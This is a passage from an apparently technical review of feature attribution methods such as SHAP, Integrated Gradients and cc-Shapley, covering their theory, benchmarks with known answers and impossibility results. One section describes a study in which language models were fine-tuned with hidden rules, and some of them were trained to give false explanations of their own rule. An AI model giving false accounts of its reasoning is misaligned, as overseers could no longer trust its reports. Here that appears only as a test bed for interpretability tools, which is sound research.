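The detector's output showed that the cause was artificial outliers, created by mixing two ordinary points. This is an unfavourable case for interventional SHAP, because the detector's only task is to react when near-copies disagree. A network that responds smoothly to disagreement would be affected less. Still, many users are exposed to this problem. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for explaining tree models, draw absent features independently of the present ones by default.

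For repeated context, using background rows that all have the same context as the input removes the mixtures. Each copy then keeps its value whether it is treated as present or absent, so the context gets zero attribution by design, as it does with a same-context baseline.

### Filling in absent features as the data predict

Conditional SHAP is the general remedy that Frye and colleagues favour. It defines the payoff of a set S of known features as

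v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

which is the network's average output over real inputs that match the known features. Once c1 is known, c2 is known too, so the copies never disagree. Two networks that agree on all real inputs get the same attributions, and the number M in the constructed function no longer matters.

Conditional SHAP works on the constructed margin. Suppose that half of all films have a favourite actor, independently of each other and of the evening. The margin for real inputs is o1 − o2, so learning the context does not change its expected value. Conditional SHAP therefore gives both copies 0 and gives o1 and o2 0.5 each, without requiring the copies to be grouped first.

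When the context predicts an option feature, conditional SHAP can give credit to inputs the model doesn't use. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with two features that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, and a model f = x1 that reads only the first. At x1 = x2 = 1, the output is 1/2 above its average. Knowing x2 reveals x1, so conditional SHAP gives each feature 1/4. Interventional SHAP gives x1 the full 1/2 and x2 nothing.

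Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression fitted to data on 442 patients. Seven of the model's ten features had zero weight, yet conditional SHAP assigned credit to all seven, while Baseline Shapley assigned them none. Conditional SHAP could therefore lead an auditor to conclude that a model uses a protected attribute when it doesn't.

Janzing and colleagues argue that interventional SHAP is right in principle, not just a convenient approximation. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the things they describe affect one another. To find an input's effect, we should therefore set that input and leave the others with their usual distribution. If we only observe the input's value, we also learn about the others.

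Frye and colleagues reply with a case in which this view seems too narrow. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it to depend less on the feature for sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 per cent of the data, but its interventional SHAP value for sex was zero. Conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both networks. The zero correctly shows that the adjusted network no longer used the sex feature, but it is misleading about the network's use of information about sex, which other features could still supply.

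The two methods thus measure different things, and Sarpong and Commey note that their payoffs agree only when the features are independent. Frye and colleagues trained a separate model on every subset of ten features, 1,024 models in all, and computed Shapley values from the models' accuracy. These values agreed with the conditional SHAP values for a single model trained on all ten features. Conditional SHAP is therefore a good guide to which features carry information about an outcome, but it doesn't reliably show which inputs a network uses.

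### How redundant features change conditional SHAP

Even as a measure of information, conditional SHAP depends on how many times a feature appears. Kumar and colleagues add to features A and B a third, C, that always equals B. Let Δ(A, ∅) be the change in payoff when A joins first, and Δ(A, B) the change when A joins after B. With only A and B, the attribution of A is the plain average of these two numbers. With C added, it becomes

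φ(A) = ⅓ Δ(A, ∅) + ⅔ Δ(A, B)

because A now comes before both copies in only a third of the orders. The attribution of A changes although no real prediction has changed. With k copies, A comes first with probability 1/(k + 1), and otherwise at least one copy has already revealed everything the others could.

When this is applied to f = c × o, where c and o are independent and each average zero, knowing only one of them leaves the expected output at zero, so whichever becomes known second gets all the credit. With k copies of c, the option feature o therefore gets k/(k + 1) of the output. Ordinary SHAP gave it the same share when a constructed network took the maximum of the copies, but here the share doesn't depend on how the network combines them.

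More copies can also raise the context's credit. Suppose the constructed recommender tends to list a film with a favourite actor first when the user has a free evening, so that o1 = 1 on 80 per cent of free evenings and 20 per cent of busy ones, while o2 stays independent. For the usual user and films, the context's total under conditional SHAP is:

| Positions holding the context | Constructed margin, total of 1 | c × o, share of output |
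|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

The context itself cancels in the constructed margin, so all of its credit comes from predicting o1. Its share grows with more copies because at least one is more likely to join before o1 and provide the context's information about o1. Treating the copies as one player restores the first row's values in both columns.

Kumar and colleagues point out that if B is a sensitive attribute and C is a seemingly harmless feature that matches it perfectly, two auditors who disagree about whether to include C will report different influence for B. One proposed fix uses only orders that add a cause before its effects, so a redundant effect receives no attribution, but the results then depend on the analyst's causal knowledge. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and interventional SHAP a catch-22.

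Conditional SHAP is also hard to compute. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distributions are usually unknown and must be approximated. Using only exact matches in the training data fails for continuous features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if none of an input's feature values appear elsewhere in the data, fixing any one feature leaves that input as the only match. The first feature added then gets all the credit, and averaging over the possible orders gives every feature an equal share regardless of the model. Averaging over nearby values helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi's attributions changed with how close a value had to be to be included.

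*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise: draw absent features independently, as interventional SHAP does, then discard the draws that fall outside the region where real data lie. This protects the explanation from the model's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data. It also reduces the influence of imperfect correlations, but it does not help with exact copies. In Janzing and colleagues' example, once x2 is fixed at 1, the only remaining draws have x1 = 1, so x2 again receives an attribution of 1/4 even though the model never uses it.

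### Reading attributions as facts about the world

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, object that even exact Shapley values for an ideal predictor can mislead people who use them to learn about causes. In their invented example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. Yet C gets negative attributions when it is high, as if a large breakfast protected against the disease.

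This is because breakfast could also explain a high reading. Martin and Haufe's formulas imply that a patient with a glucose reading of 120 has a 99 per cent chance of diabetes if they ate no carbohydrate (C = 0), but less than a 1 per cent chance if C = 60. This is collider bias, in which two independent causes become associated once we know their common effect.

Their alternative, cc-Shapley, measures the importance of a feature X in the context of other features S as

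E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where do(S) means that someone sets the features in S from outside instead of observing them. A glucose reading set by hand reveals nothing about breakfast or diabetes, so C gets zero. In a second simulation, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective against diabetes, and cc-Shapley reversed the sign.

This objection is more about the disease than the predictor. A good predictor should lower its estimate after a large breakfast, and a negative attribution for C describes that behaviour correctly. Someone asking why the constructed recommender chose a film wants to know about the program, so the objection applies only if they then treat the answer as a fact about the user. The method also needs a known causal graph and two fitted models for each feature and context, so in its present form it can't be used on large inputs.

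Causal knowledge also does not settle how to credit copies. Suppose X2 is a copy of a feature X1 that is informative about Y. Setting X2 from outside leaves the relation between X1 and Y intact, so X1 keeps its full importance in every context under cc-Shapley. X2 is fully informative alone but uninformative once X1 is set from outside, so it gets half as much importance as X1. Their combined credit is one and a half times the change in prediction that they explain.

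## Tests on networks where the right answer is known

Anyone can check an attribution for the constructed recommender against its formulas. Trained networks have no formulas that people can read, so researchers test attribution methods by designing the data, the network or the input so that only some features matter. They then compare the attributions with that design. This is a stricter test than randising a network's weights, which only shows whether an explanation depends on the network at all. None of the networks in these tests received the same context beside each of several options, but most of the tests check for a similar error, in which a method gives credit to inputs that don't affect the output.

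### Slopes that highlight an empty block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset called BlockMNIST from MNIST's handwritten digits. Each picture has two blocks stacked in random order. The signal block contains a 0 or a 1, which determines the class. The null block contains the same square with lines through it for both classes. They trained a ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and a plain multilayer network. Both reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and setting every pixel of the null block to zero changed almost none of the predictions.

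A good explanation should therefore highlight the digit alone, but the slopes of the logit highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. When the informative part of the input moves around, the slopes for one picture also highlight the places where it appears in other pictures. To test this, they trained new networks on pictures that all had the digit at the top, and the slopes then highlighted only the digit. The same happened after adversarial training, which adds small, deliberately misleading changes to the training pictures. Only the training differed between these tests, so the highlighted null block reflects how the standard networks respond to their inputs.

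They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified task. In its noise-free form with ten inputs, one of the first five is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other nine are 0. The very wide network in their proof gives each example an output proportional to

x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5

so the slopes for all five inputs are equal, although only one input carries the signal. A trained network with 10,000 hidden units behaved in the same way.

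With a baseline of zeros, IG and Baseline Shapley would give the signal input all the credit for this sum, because the other inputs equal their baseline values. In BlockMNIST, the bright lines in the null block differ from a black baseline, so the null block can receive credit. IG highlighted the null block in both standard networks, as did four other methods, including LRP. Shah and colleagues did not test SHAP.

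Highlighting the null block is less clearly a mistake. Suppose a network answers 0 unless it detects a 1 in either block. Its answer for a picture of a 0 then depends on both blocks lacking a 1, although blacking out the null block would not change that answer. The slopes in the null block may also correctly describe what the network would do if strokes of a digit appeared there. But the attribution then describes a change that never happens, because no BlockMNIST picture has digits in both blocks. The same is true of the constructed recommender, where no user has copies that disagree.

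Nobody knows the right answer for ordinary photographs, so Shah and colleagues trained new networks on only the pixels with the steepest slopes, or only those with the flattest. For standard ResNets on the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, the steepest pixels were less useful than the flattest when each group covered less than about 40 per cent of the picture. For a multilayer network on SVHN, a collection of house numbers, the steepest pixels were more useful, as they should be. Retraining cannot rank copies, because a new network trained without one copy can learn from another. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are uninformative when every feature carries the same information.

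### Planting features in the data or in the weights

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues built a test from photographs of bird species. They replaced the species labels with two labels assigned at random, then altered every picture in one class, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. Only the alteration predicts the label, so a network with high accuracy must rely on it. Because the absence of the alteration is also evidence, nearly all the credit should fall on the region it can occupy, whether or not a particular picture has been altered.

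Of the 100 networks they trained this way, 70 exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. SHAP did best of the five methods they tried on these networks, but when the region covered 40 per cent of the picture, SHAP gave it only 69 per cent of the credit on average. The methods found the presence of a watermark more reliably than its absence. SHAP was also better at finding conspicuous watermarks than faint ones, although people most need help with faint ones. Zhou and colleagues did not test IG.

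Their measure adds up absolute attributions, so it penalises a method that scatters small positive and negative credits over the rest of the picture, even if these cancel out. The same kind of measure gives the context 95 per cent of the constructed margin. The 69 per cent may therefore understate how well SHAP's signed totals would have done.

A network also may not learn all of a feature planted in its training data. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on pictures with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data but used only the objects at the edge. An attribution that ignored the centre would have been correct for this network, but would have counted as an error if judged by the design of the data.

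To remove this doubt, Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, and it identifies the most common foreground colour in a picture. The logit for each colour is the number of pixels of that colour. After softmax, pixels of one colour raise its probability and pixels of other foreground colours lower it, so correct attributions include both positive and negative values. The test score combines the share of credit that falls on relevant pixels with the extent to which relevant pixels receive credit, and a method must score at least 0.5 to pass.

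IG passed when its baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey, but failed when the baseline was black. The grey baseline made the test easier because it gave every background pixel zero credit, and all the other pixels were relevant.

Deep SHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. It passed the test when signs were ignored and failed when positive or negative credit was measured alone. The signs matter for repeated inputs because the constructed copies' credits of +9 and −9 cancel only if both signs are right.

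A network built so that the right answer is known may not resemble a trained one. Under Zhang and colleagues' formulas, a detector for orange (red 255, green 127, blue 0) responds only to colours less than one unit away. On IG's straight line from the grey background (20, 20, 20) to orange, the detector's output changes only over the last 1/362 of the way. An IG sum with 300 evenly spaced points would have only one point in that stretch. Trained networks usually respond more gradually.

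Zhang and colleagues also used the known answer to check a test that is commonly used when no such answer is available. The test inserts pixels in order of attribution and tracks the network's output. They ranked attribution methods by this test and by the known answer, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.42. The correlation fell to 0.02 when they made the network react unpredictably to colours outside its design, as a trained network might. When the test deleted pixels instead, the same change lowered the correlation from 0.61 to 0.47. A poor score on such a test can therefore result from the altered pictures being off-distribution rather than from wrong attributions.

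### Patches with no effect and patches that replace each other

In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) used a trained ImageNet classifier and designed the input rather than the network. They started with an image of random noise and adjusted small patches until each had a chosen effect on the classifier's logits. One patch raised the logit of class A. A second, the null patch, activated class B but left A's logit unchanged, whether or not the first patch was present.

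An explanation of A's logit should give the null patch no credit. Across 1,000 such pictures, the null patch's credit relative to the total averaged 0.53 under IG and 1.03 under Deep SHAP. It was 0.05 under Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the output. Khakzar and colleagues also compared explanations for the two classes in pictures that contained a patch for each. IG and Deep SHAP again shifted only part of their credit from one patch to the other.

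These results fit other evidence that explanations of single logits can credit irrelevant inputs, but the null patch may not have been completely irrelevant. The adjustment procedure checked A's logit only with whole patches present or absent, and it could make the patch's effect small but not exactly zero. IG's path runs through faded versions of the patch, which may well have affected the logit. Single pixels can also raise or lower the logit even when the patch as a whole has no effect.

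Khakzar and colleagues ran the test closest to one with repeated inputs. They used pictures with two patches, either of which produced the same output as both together, much like the copies in the constructed maximum. They wanted a method to credit both patches equally, and measured this by the correlation between the patches' credits across pictures. The correlation was 0.21 for IG, 0.22 for Deep SHAP and −0.68 for Extremal Perturbation, which tended to keep one patch and drop the other.

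But a correlation does not measure how equally the two patches share credit. Suppose the output rises by the same amount in every picture and the two patches receive all the credit. By completeness, their credits then add up to a constant, so whenever one gets slightly more than half, the other gets slightly less. The correlation would be −1 even if every split were nearly equal.

### Language models with planted rules

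These four studies all used small image datasets or artificial pictures for their known answers. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger test on language models, in which gradient methods succeeded where other tools failed.

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, each to follow a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model reads ten fields that describe a car and answers yes or no on whether to buy it. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. The researchers kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95 per cent of validation examples. A third of the models also learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and the rest learned no explanation.

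A second language model, GPT-5.1, then tried to work out each rule from ten examples of the fine-tuned model's answers, with or without the output of one interpretability tool. A third model applied the inferred rule to 90 new inputs. One tool gave the size of the slopes of the margin between "yes" and "no" for each field. Another, RelP, used slopes based on LRP's rules instead of ordinary ones. The last column below is a score out of 100 for naming the right fields.

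| Extra information, besides ten examples | Accuracy, no explanation learned | Accuracy, true explanation learned | Accuracy, false explanation learned | Right fields, no explanation learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Slopes | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |

When the models had learned to explain themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. Otherwise, the two gradient methods helped GPT-5.1 more than anything else it was given. Tools that read the model's internal activations, including one that traces circuits, gave no reliable benefit. With three examples instead of ten, RelP's lead over giving GPT-5.1 no extra information grew to about 10 points for models that hadn't learned to explain themselves truthfully.

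The gains in accuracy are small compared with the margins of error, which are about 2 points either way for each average. But every method used the same models and examples, accuracy rose in all three groups, and the gains in naming the right fields are much larger. For rules with four fields, RelP raised the score for naming them from 34 to 57, while accuracy rose only from 57 to 61 per cent. Knowing the fields is not enough to predict the answers, because a tree of that depth has 15 tests, and slopes don't reveal the thresholds those tests use.

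Zhong and colleagues also examined the tools' scores directly, without GPT-5.1. In 80 of the car models, whether a field belonged to the rule explained 56 per cent of the variation in RelP's scores and 19 per cent of the variation in the slopes' scores. For the other tools, it explained at most 2 per cent. The logit lens's scores, for example, depended mostly on which field was being scored, whatever the rule. An automated research agent then tried 78 variants over about 25 hours and improved on RelP's accuracy by only 1 to 2 points.

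This success is consistent with the failures on BlockMNIST because every path through one of these trees tests the same fields, though sometimes in a different order. The fields that matter for one input therefore matter for the others too, so a method that leaked features from other inputs would do just as well here, as with BlockMNIST when the digit was always at the top. Slopes can thus show what a network uses in general without reliably showing what it used for a particular input.

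Zhong and colleagues tested neither SHAP nor IG. Their slope scores use no baseline and are unsigned, and each field appears once, in its own words. The results support gradients as evidence of which inputs a model uses, but they don't show how well completeness-based methods would divide credit among those inputs.

### A benchmark that takes its answers from the labels

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, did compare SHAP and IG, on three invented tasks with 20 features and three classes. In each task, a formula computes a score for every class from five or six of the features, and the class with the highest score, after some random noise, becomes the label. In the interaction task, the scores are

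s0 = x0x1 + x2

s1 = x3x4 + x5

s2 = x0x3 + x1x4

Katakam trained a network with four hidden layers on 4,000 examples of each task and explained the logit of the predicted class. The right answer for each feature was its slope in the formula for that class's score, multiplied by its value. SHAP here means Deep SHAP with 200 background examples.

The comparison also included LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near the input, and a new method, AGOP-IxG. This method first averages the products of slopes over the training data into a matrix,

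M = average of g gᵀ

where g is the list of slopes for one example. It drops the weakest directions in M, multiplies the slopes at the input by what remains, and multiplies each result by the feature's distance from its average. Slopes in directions that rarely matter across the data therefore count for little.

The table gives the average rank correlation with the right answer, followed by the share of absolute credit that went to irrelevant features:

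| Method | Linear task | Sparse nonlinear task | Interaction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71; 0.07 | 0.52; 0.24 | 0.53; 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.64; 0.16 | 0.51; 0.41 | 0.47; 0.50 |
| IG | 0.56; 0.25 | 0.40; 0.45 | 0.43; 0.53 |
| Slope times input | 0.52; 0.30 | 0.40; 0.46 | 0.43; 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.70; 0.17 | 0.36; 0.62 | 0.23; 0.63 |

Every method did better than spreading the credit evenly over all 20 features, which would give the irrelevant ones 0.75 of the credit in the first two tasks and 0.70 in the third. SHAP did better than IG on both measures in all three tasks. AGOP-IxG, a gradient method like IG, did better still, and it took at most a tenth of a second on a test set that took SHAP 33 seconds.

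However, these figures measure distance from the label formula, and the networks did not learn only that formula. In the two nonlinear tasks, they reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data even though noise had changed some of the labels. To fit those labels, a network has to learn accidental patterns, and there are plenty of these in the irrelevant features. Some of the credit that SHAP and IG gave to those features may therefore accurately describe the network. AGOP-IxG filters out slopes that are unusual across the data, so it could score better by matching the formula more closely while describing the network less accurately. Katakam left out misclassified examples because the network may have used other features for them, but a network can also do this when its prediction is right.

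The labels also don't fully determine the formula used to define the right answer. Adding the same term to all three scores, like the 9c in the constructed recommender, would change the supposedly right attributions but none of the labels. In the interaction task, the right attributions to x3, x4 and x5 are zero for an example of the first class, although these features determine how close the other two classes' scores came to the first's. A contrastive explanation would score lower for crediting them.

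On two real datasets, one about income and one about credit card defaults, Katakam removed the highest-ranked features by replacing them with their averages, then retrained the network. The five methods scored almost the same, with the area under the curve of accuracy against features removed varying by less than 0.01. On the income data, removing the top 5 to 10 per cent of features raised accuracy slightly, from 81.5 to about 82 per cent, for every method except LIME. Katakam suggests that the retrained networks switched to correlated features. Near-copies of features would therefore make this test insensitive to differences between the methods.

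### Explaining a probe but testing the language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied SHAP and IG inside the language model GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that translates a model's internal activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their autoencoder produced 32,768 features from one layer.

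Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using these features. The linear probe was 76 per cent accurate, and the other, a small neural network restricted to 116 features, was 74 per cent accurate. They then explained the probes' outputs using SHAP, IG and a third method that multiplies a single slope by the distance from the baseline. To find the true effect of a feature, they changed it inside GPT-2 and measured how much the difference between the logits of "wonderful" and "awful" changed.

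For the small network, the size of a feature's average attribution had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the size of its effect, under both SHAP and IG. With signs included, the correlations were −0.16 and −0.05, and neither differed reliably from zero. The attribution methods correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no evidence that they are faithful. That conclusion is sound whatever caused the low correlations with the features' effects.

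Those low scores could arise without any error in SHAP or IG, because the attributions explain a probe, while the effects were measured in GPT-2. A feature can help a probe recognise positive reviews without making GPT-2 more likely to write "wonderful". The linear probe is the clearest example. All three methods explain a linear function exactly, but their attributions for this probe still had correlations with the effects in GPT-2 of only 0.26 for size and −0.05 for direction.

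The direction score for the linear probe also suffers from averaging. The average attribution of feature j over the test sentences is

wⱼ × (average of feature j in the test sentences − average of feature j in the background sentences)

Both sets of sentences are random samples of the same reviews, so the bracketed term differs from zero only by chance, and its sign is random. A feature that strongly favours positive reviews can get a negative average because it was slightly more active in the 100 background sentences. The probe's weights do not include this term, and their correlation with the signed effects was 0.41. SHAP values for the small network also average to about zero, because swapping a test sentence with a background sentence reverses their signs.

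Attributions for single sentences avoid this cancellation, and they matched the direction of the effects better than the averaged attributions did. Among the features active in a sentence, their average correlation with the signed effects of removing a feature was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the small network. The averaged attributions scored −0.31 and −0.44. Single-sentence attributions were no better at matching the size of the effects, and for the small network they were clearly worse, scoring 0.08 against 0.37 for the averaged attributions.

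Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. In 100 pairs they added a clause expressing a feeling, and in another 100 they deleted the one emotional word. They then scored how well attributions picked out the features whose activation had changed, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. SHAP scored 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions, although GPT-2's margin moved in the expected direction for 77 per cent of the deletions.

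Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The choice of baseline is a simpler explanation. A feature that responded to the deleted word is usually inactive in the edited sentence, so its attribution under the linear probe is −wⱼ times its background average, which is close to zero if the feature is rarely active. With the original sentence as the baseline, the lost features would receive credit again. They ruled that baseline out because it makes the scores proportional to the change in activation, which the scores are supposed to detect in this test.

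## What a high or zero score proves about dependence

A nonzero score from IG or Baseline Shapley proves only that the output depends on the feature for some inputs, because both methods give zero to any feature that the network ignores. A zero doesn't prove that the network ignores the feature, although people usually read it that way. In the constructed recommender, o2 gets zero against a baseline of zeros, even though giving the second film a favourite actor would lower the margin from 1 to 0.

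A nonzero score proves little if the network depends on the feature only for inputs that never occur. For example, Baseline Shapley gave credit for the constructed term 3(c1 − c2)² × o, which is zero on every real input. A nonzero score from conditional SHAP doesn't prove any dependence at all, since the method can credit a feature that the network never uses.

### Bending a function away from the input

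Users often want to know something more specific, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that no attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and IG, can reliably answer such local questions.

A constructed network f with one feature, input x = 1 and baseline 0 shows why. With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0). Suppose f is linear between 0.9 and 1.1, with f(1) = 1. From 0.9 down to 0, f follows another straight line to any value we choose for f(0).

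| Constructed function near x = 1 | Slope there | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rising | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rising | 1 | 6 | 1 | −5 |
| Falling | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Falling | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The attribution depends only on the two ends, so a rising, a falling and a flat function all get the same score of 1. These functions are ordinary. The third row is approximately 6 − 5.67x + 6.67 ReLU(x − 0.9), which needs a single ReLU, and the last row has the same form as the saturating network that motivated IG. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted the feature to get credit there despite its zero slope, so IG discards information about the local slope by design.

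The theorem measures a test by its sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a test uses the attribution to decide whether the output rises when x rises slightly. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of correctly answering yes across all networks whose output does rise. Its specificity is its lowest probability of correctly answering no across all networks whose output does not. These definitions are stricter than the usual ones, which average over cases.

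Guessing yes with probability p, without looking at the network, gives a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. No test based on the attribution can have a higher total. The first and fourth rows of the constructed table have the same attribution, so the test must return yes for both with the same probability, q. Its sensitivity is therefore at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q.

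A test that uses the attributions of all the features does no better than one that uses a single score. If a network adds up separate functions of its features, IG and Baseline Shapley give each feature the change in its own function between baseline and input. We can therefore produce any list of attributions by changing these functions separately, without changing how the network behaves near the input.

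The construction works only if the set of possible models includes these bent functions. According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, neural networks easily meet this condition. Linear models do not, because their slope is the same everywhere. For a linear model, dividing a feature's attribution by its distance from the baseline gives the slope.

The baseline must also lie outside the region in question. If the constructed baseline were 0.95 instead of 0, the attribution would be 0.05 for the rising functions and −0.05 for the falling ones, and its sign would give the right answer. With a set of baselines, a few outside the region are enough to cause trouble. If just one of 100 background rows lies outside it, changing the output at that row by 100 changes the average output by 1, and the attribution with it.

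### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues applied the result to two practical tasks that require knowing what the network would do if the input changed. In recourse, someone who has received an unwanted decision wants to know which way to change a feature to get a better decision. In spurious-feature detection, a developer wants to know whether the output responds to a feature that shouldn't matter, such as the background of a photograph.

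Experiments also tested SHAP and Integrated Gradients, because a theorem about the worst network doesn't show how often ordinary networks cause errors. Both methods often did little better than guessing on these tasks.

Testing whether an explanation helps people do better than guessing takes many test cases. Someone guessing at random on 20 yes-or-no questions would get from 6 to 14 right about 96 per cent of the time, so a score of 14 would not show that the explanation had helped.

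Plain gradients work well for predicting how a very small change in a feature affects the output. In the constructed table, the slope correctly separates the rising, falling and flat functions, which is possible because gradients do not satisfy completeness. But the slope is reliable only for small steps. In the third row, lowering x from 1 to 0.9 lowers the output to 0.9, while lowering it to 0 raises the output to 6. Running the network on the changed input directly measures the effect of a larger step.

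When an input is repeated, we also have to add up the slopes for all its copies, because each slope measures the effect of changing one copy while the others stay fixed.

The theorem does not rule out that attributions can be informative when we know more about the network. If we know that an output never falls as income rises, a positive attribution for an income above the baseline is consistent with this, though the output may have levelled off before reaching the applicant's income. The theorem is also compatible with the success of Kernel SHAP in Krell and colleagues' experiments with simulated sea temperatures. They compared attributions with each cell's contribution relative to a baseline, which SHAP is meant to measure, and did not test how the output would respond to a small change.

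### Credit for features that cannot change the prediction

*Explainability is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024) makes a separate criticism, which starts from sets of features that are sufficient for a prediction. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is irrelevant to the prediction if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set.

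SHAP can give such a feature more credit than the one that settles the matter. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, show this with a model that has only four possible inputs:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1), fixing x1 at 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x2 is irrelevant. Suppose each absent feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average output is then 0.75 when both features are absent, 1 when only x1 is known, 1.25 when only x2 is known, and 1 when both are known. Adding x1 first raises the average output by 0.25, and adding it second lowers the average output by 0.25, so x1's SHAP score, the mean of these two changes, is 0. Adding x2 first raises the average output by 0.5, and adding it second changes nothing, so x2 scores 0.25. Because the features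 are independent, interventional and conditional SHAP give the same scores.

Marques-Silva and Huang give a more realistic example, in which a college predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts one activity for every honours student. For other students, the prediction depends on their field of study and whether they come from an urban household. For an honours student in the sciences from an urban household, honours status gets a score of 0, urban household gets 0.08 and field of study gets −0.5.

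A second version of the model differs only in its predictions for arts students outside the honours programme, which are 2 and 3 activities instead of 4 and 7. The score for honours status rises from 0 to 0.28 and becomes the largest of the three, even though the predictions for honours students are unchanged.

Marques-Silva and Huang measured how common such cases are by examining every non-constant function of four yes-or-no features. In more than 99 per cent of the functions, an irrelevant feature received a nonzero score. In 1.9 per cent, an irrelevant feature had the largest score. A function counts if the problem occurs at any of its 16 inputs, so these figures overstate how often a single explanation goes wrong. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, had already proved that functions with these problems exist for any number of features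 above two or three.

Scores can also mislead when the function is continuous. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, an overview by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), describes such a function with two real-valued features. At the chosen input, the feature that determines the output scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores 0.5.

The calculations are right, but they show a conflict between two questions more than a mistake in SHAP. A feature that is "irrelevant" in this sense can still affect the model's output, as x2 does strongly in the four-row model when x1 = 0. SHAP divides the difference between the output of 1 and the average of 0.75 among the features, and that average includes the rows where x1 = 0. In the college example, the honours student's score changes because the students in the comparison have changed. Someone who asks why this student differs from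 the average student may want a score that depends on the comparison group, but someone who asks what guarantees the prediction does not.

Using a single baseline can cause the same problem. In the four-row model, Baseline Shapley with a baseline of (0, 0) gives x1 a score of 0.5 and x2 a score of 1. With a baseline of (0, 1), which differs from the input only in x1, it gives x1 a score of −0.5 and x2 a score of zero. The negative score is correct, because changing x1 from 0 to 1 with x2 at 1 lowers the output from 1.5 to 1.

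### A payoff based on guarantees

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula and replace the payoff. The new payoff of a set S is

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

For models with numerical outputs, the user decides how large a change in output counts as a different prediction. If any change counts, the payoff in the four-row model is 1 for every set of features that contains x1 and 0 for the rest, so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that under this payoff a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

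Unlike ordinary SHAP scores, these scores can't be negative, and they don't add up to a change in the output. They are also harder to compute. For some types of logical circuit, fast algorithms exist for ordinary SHAP scores, but computing the new scores is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast in all cases.

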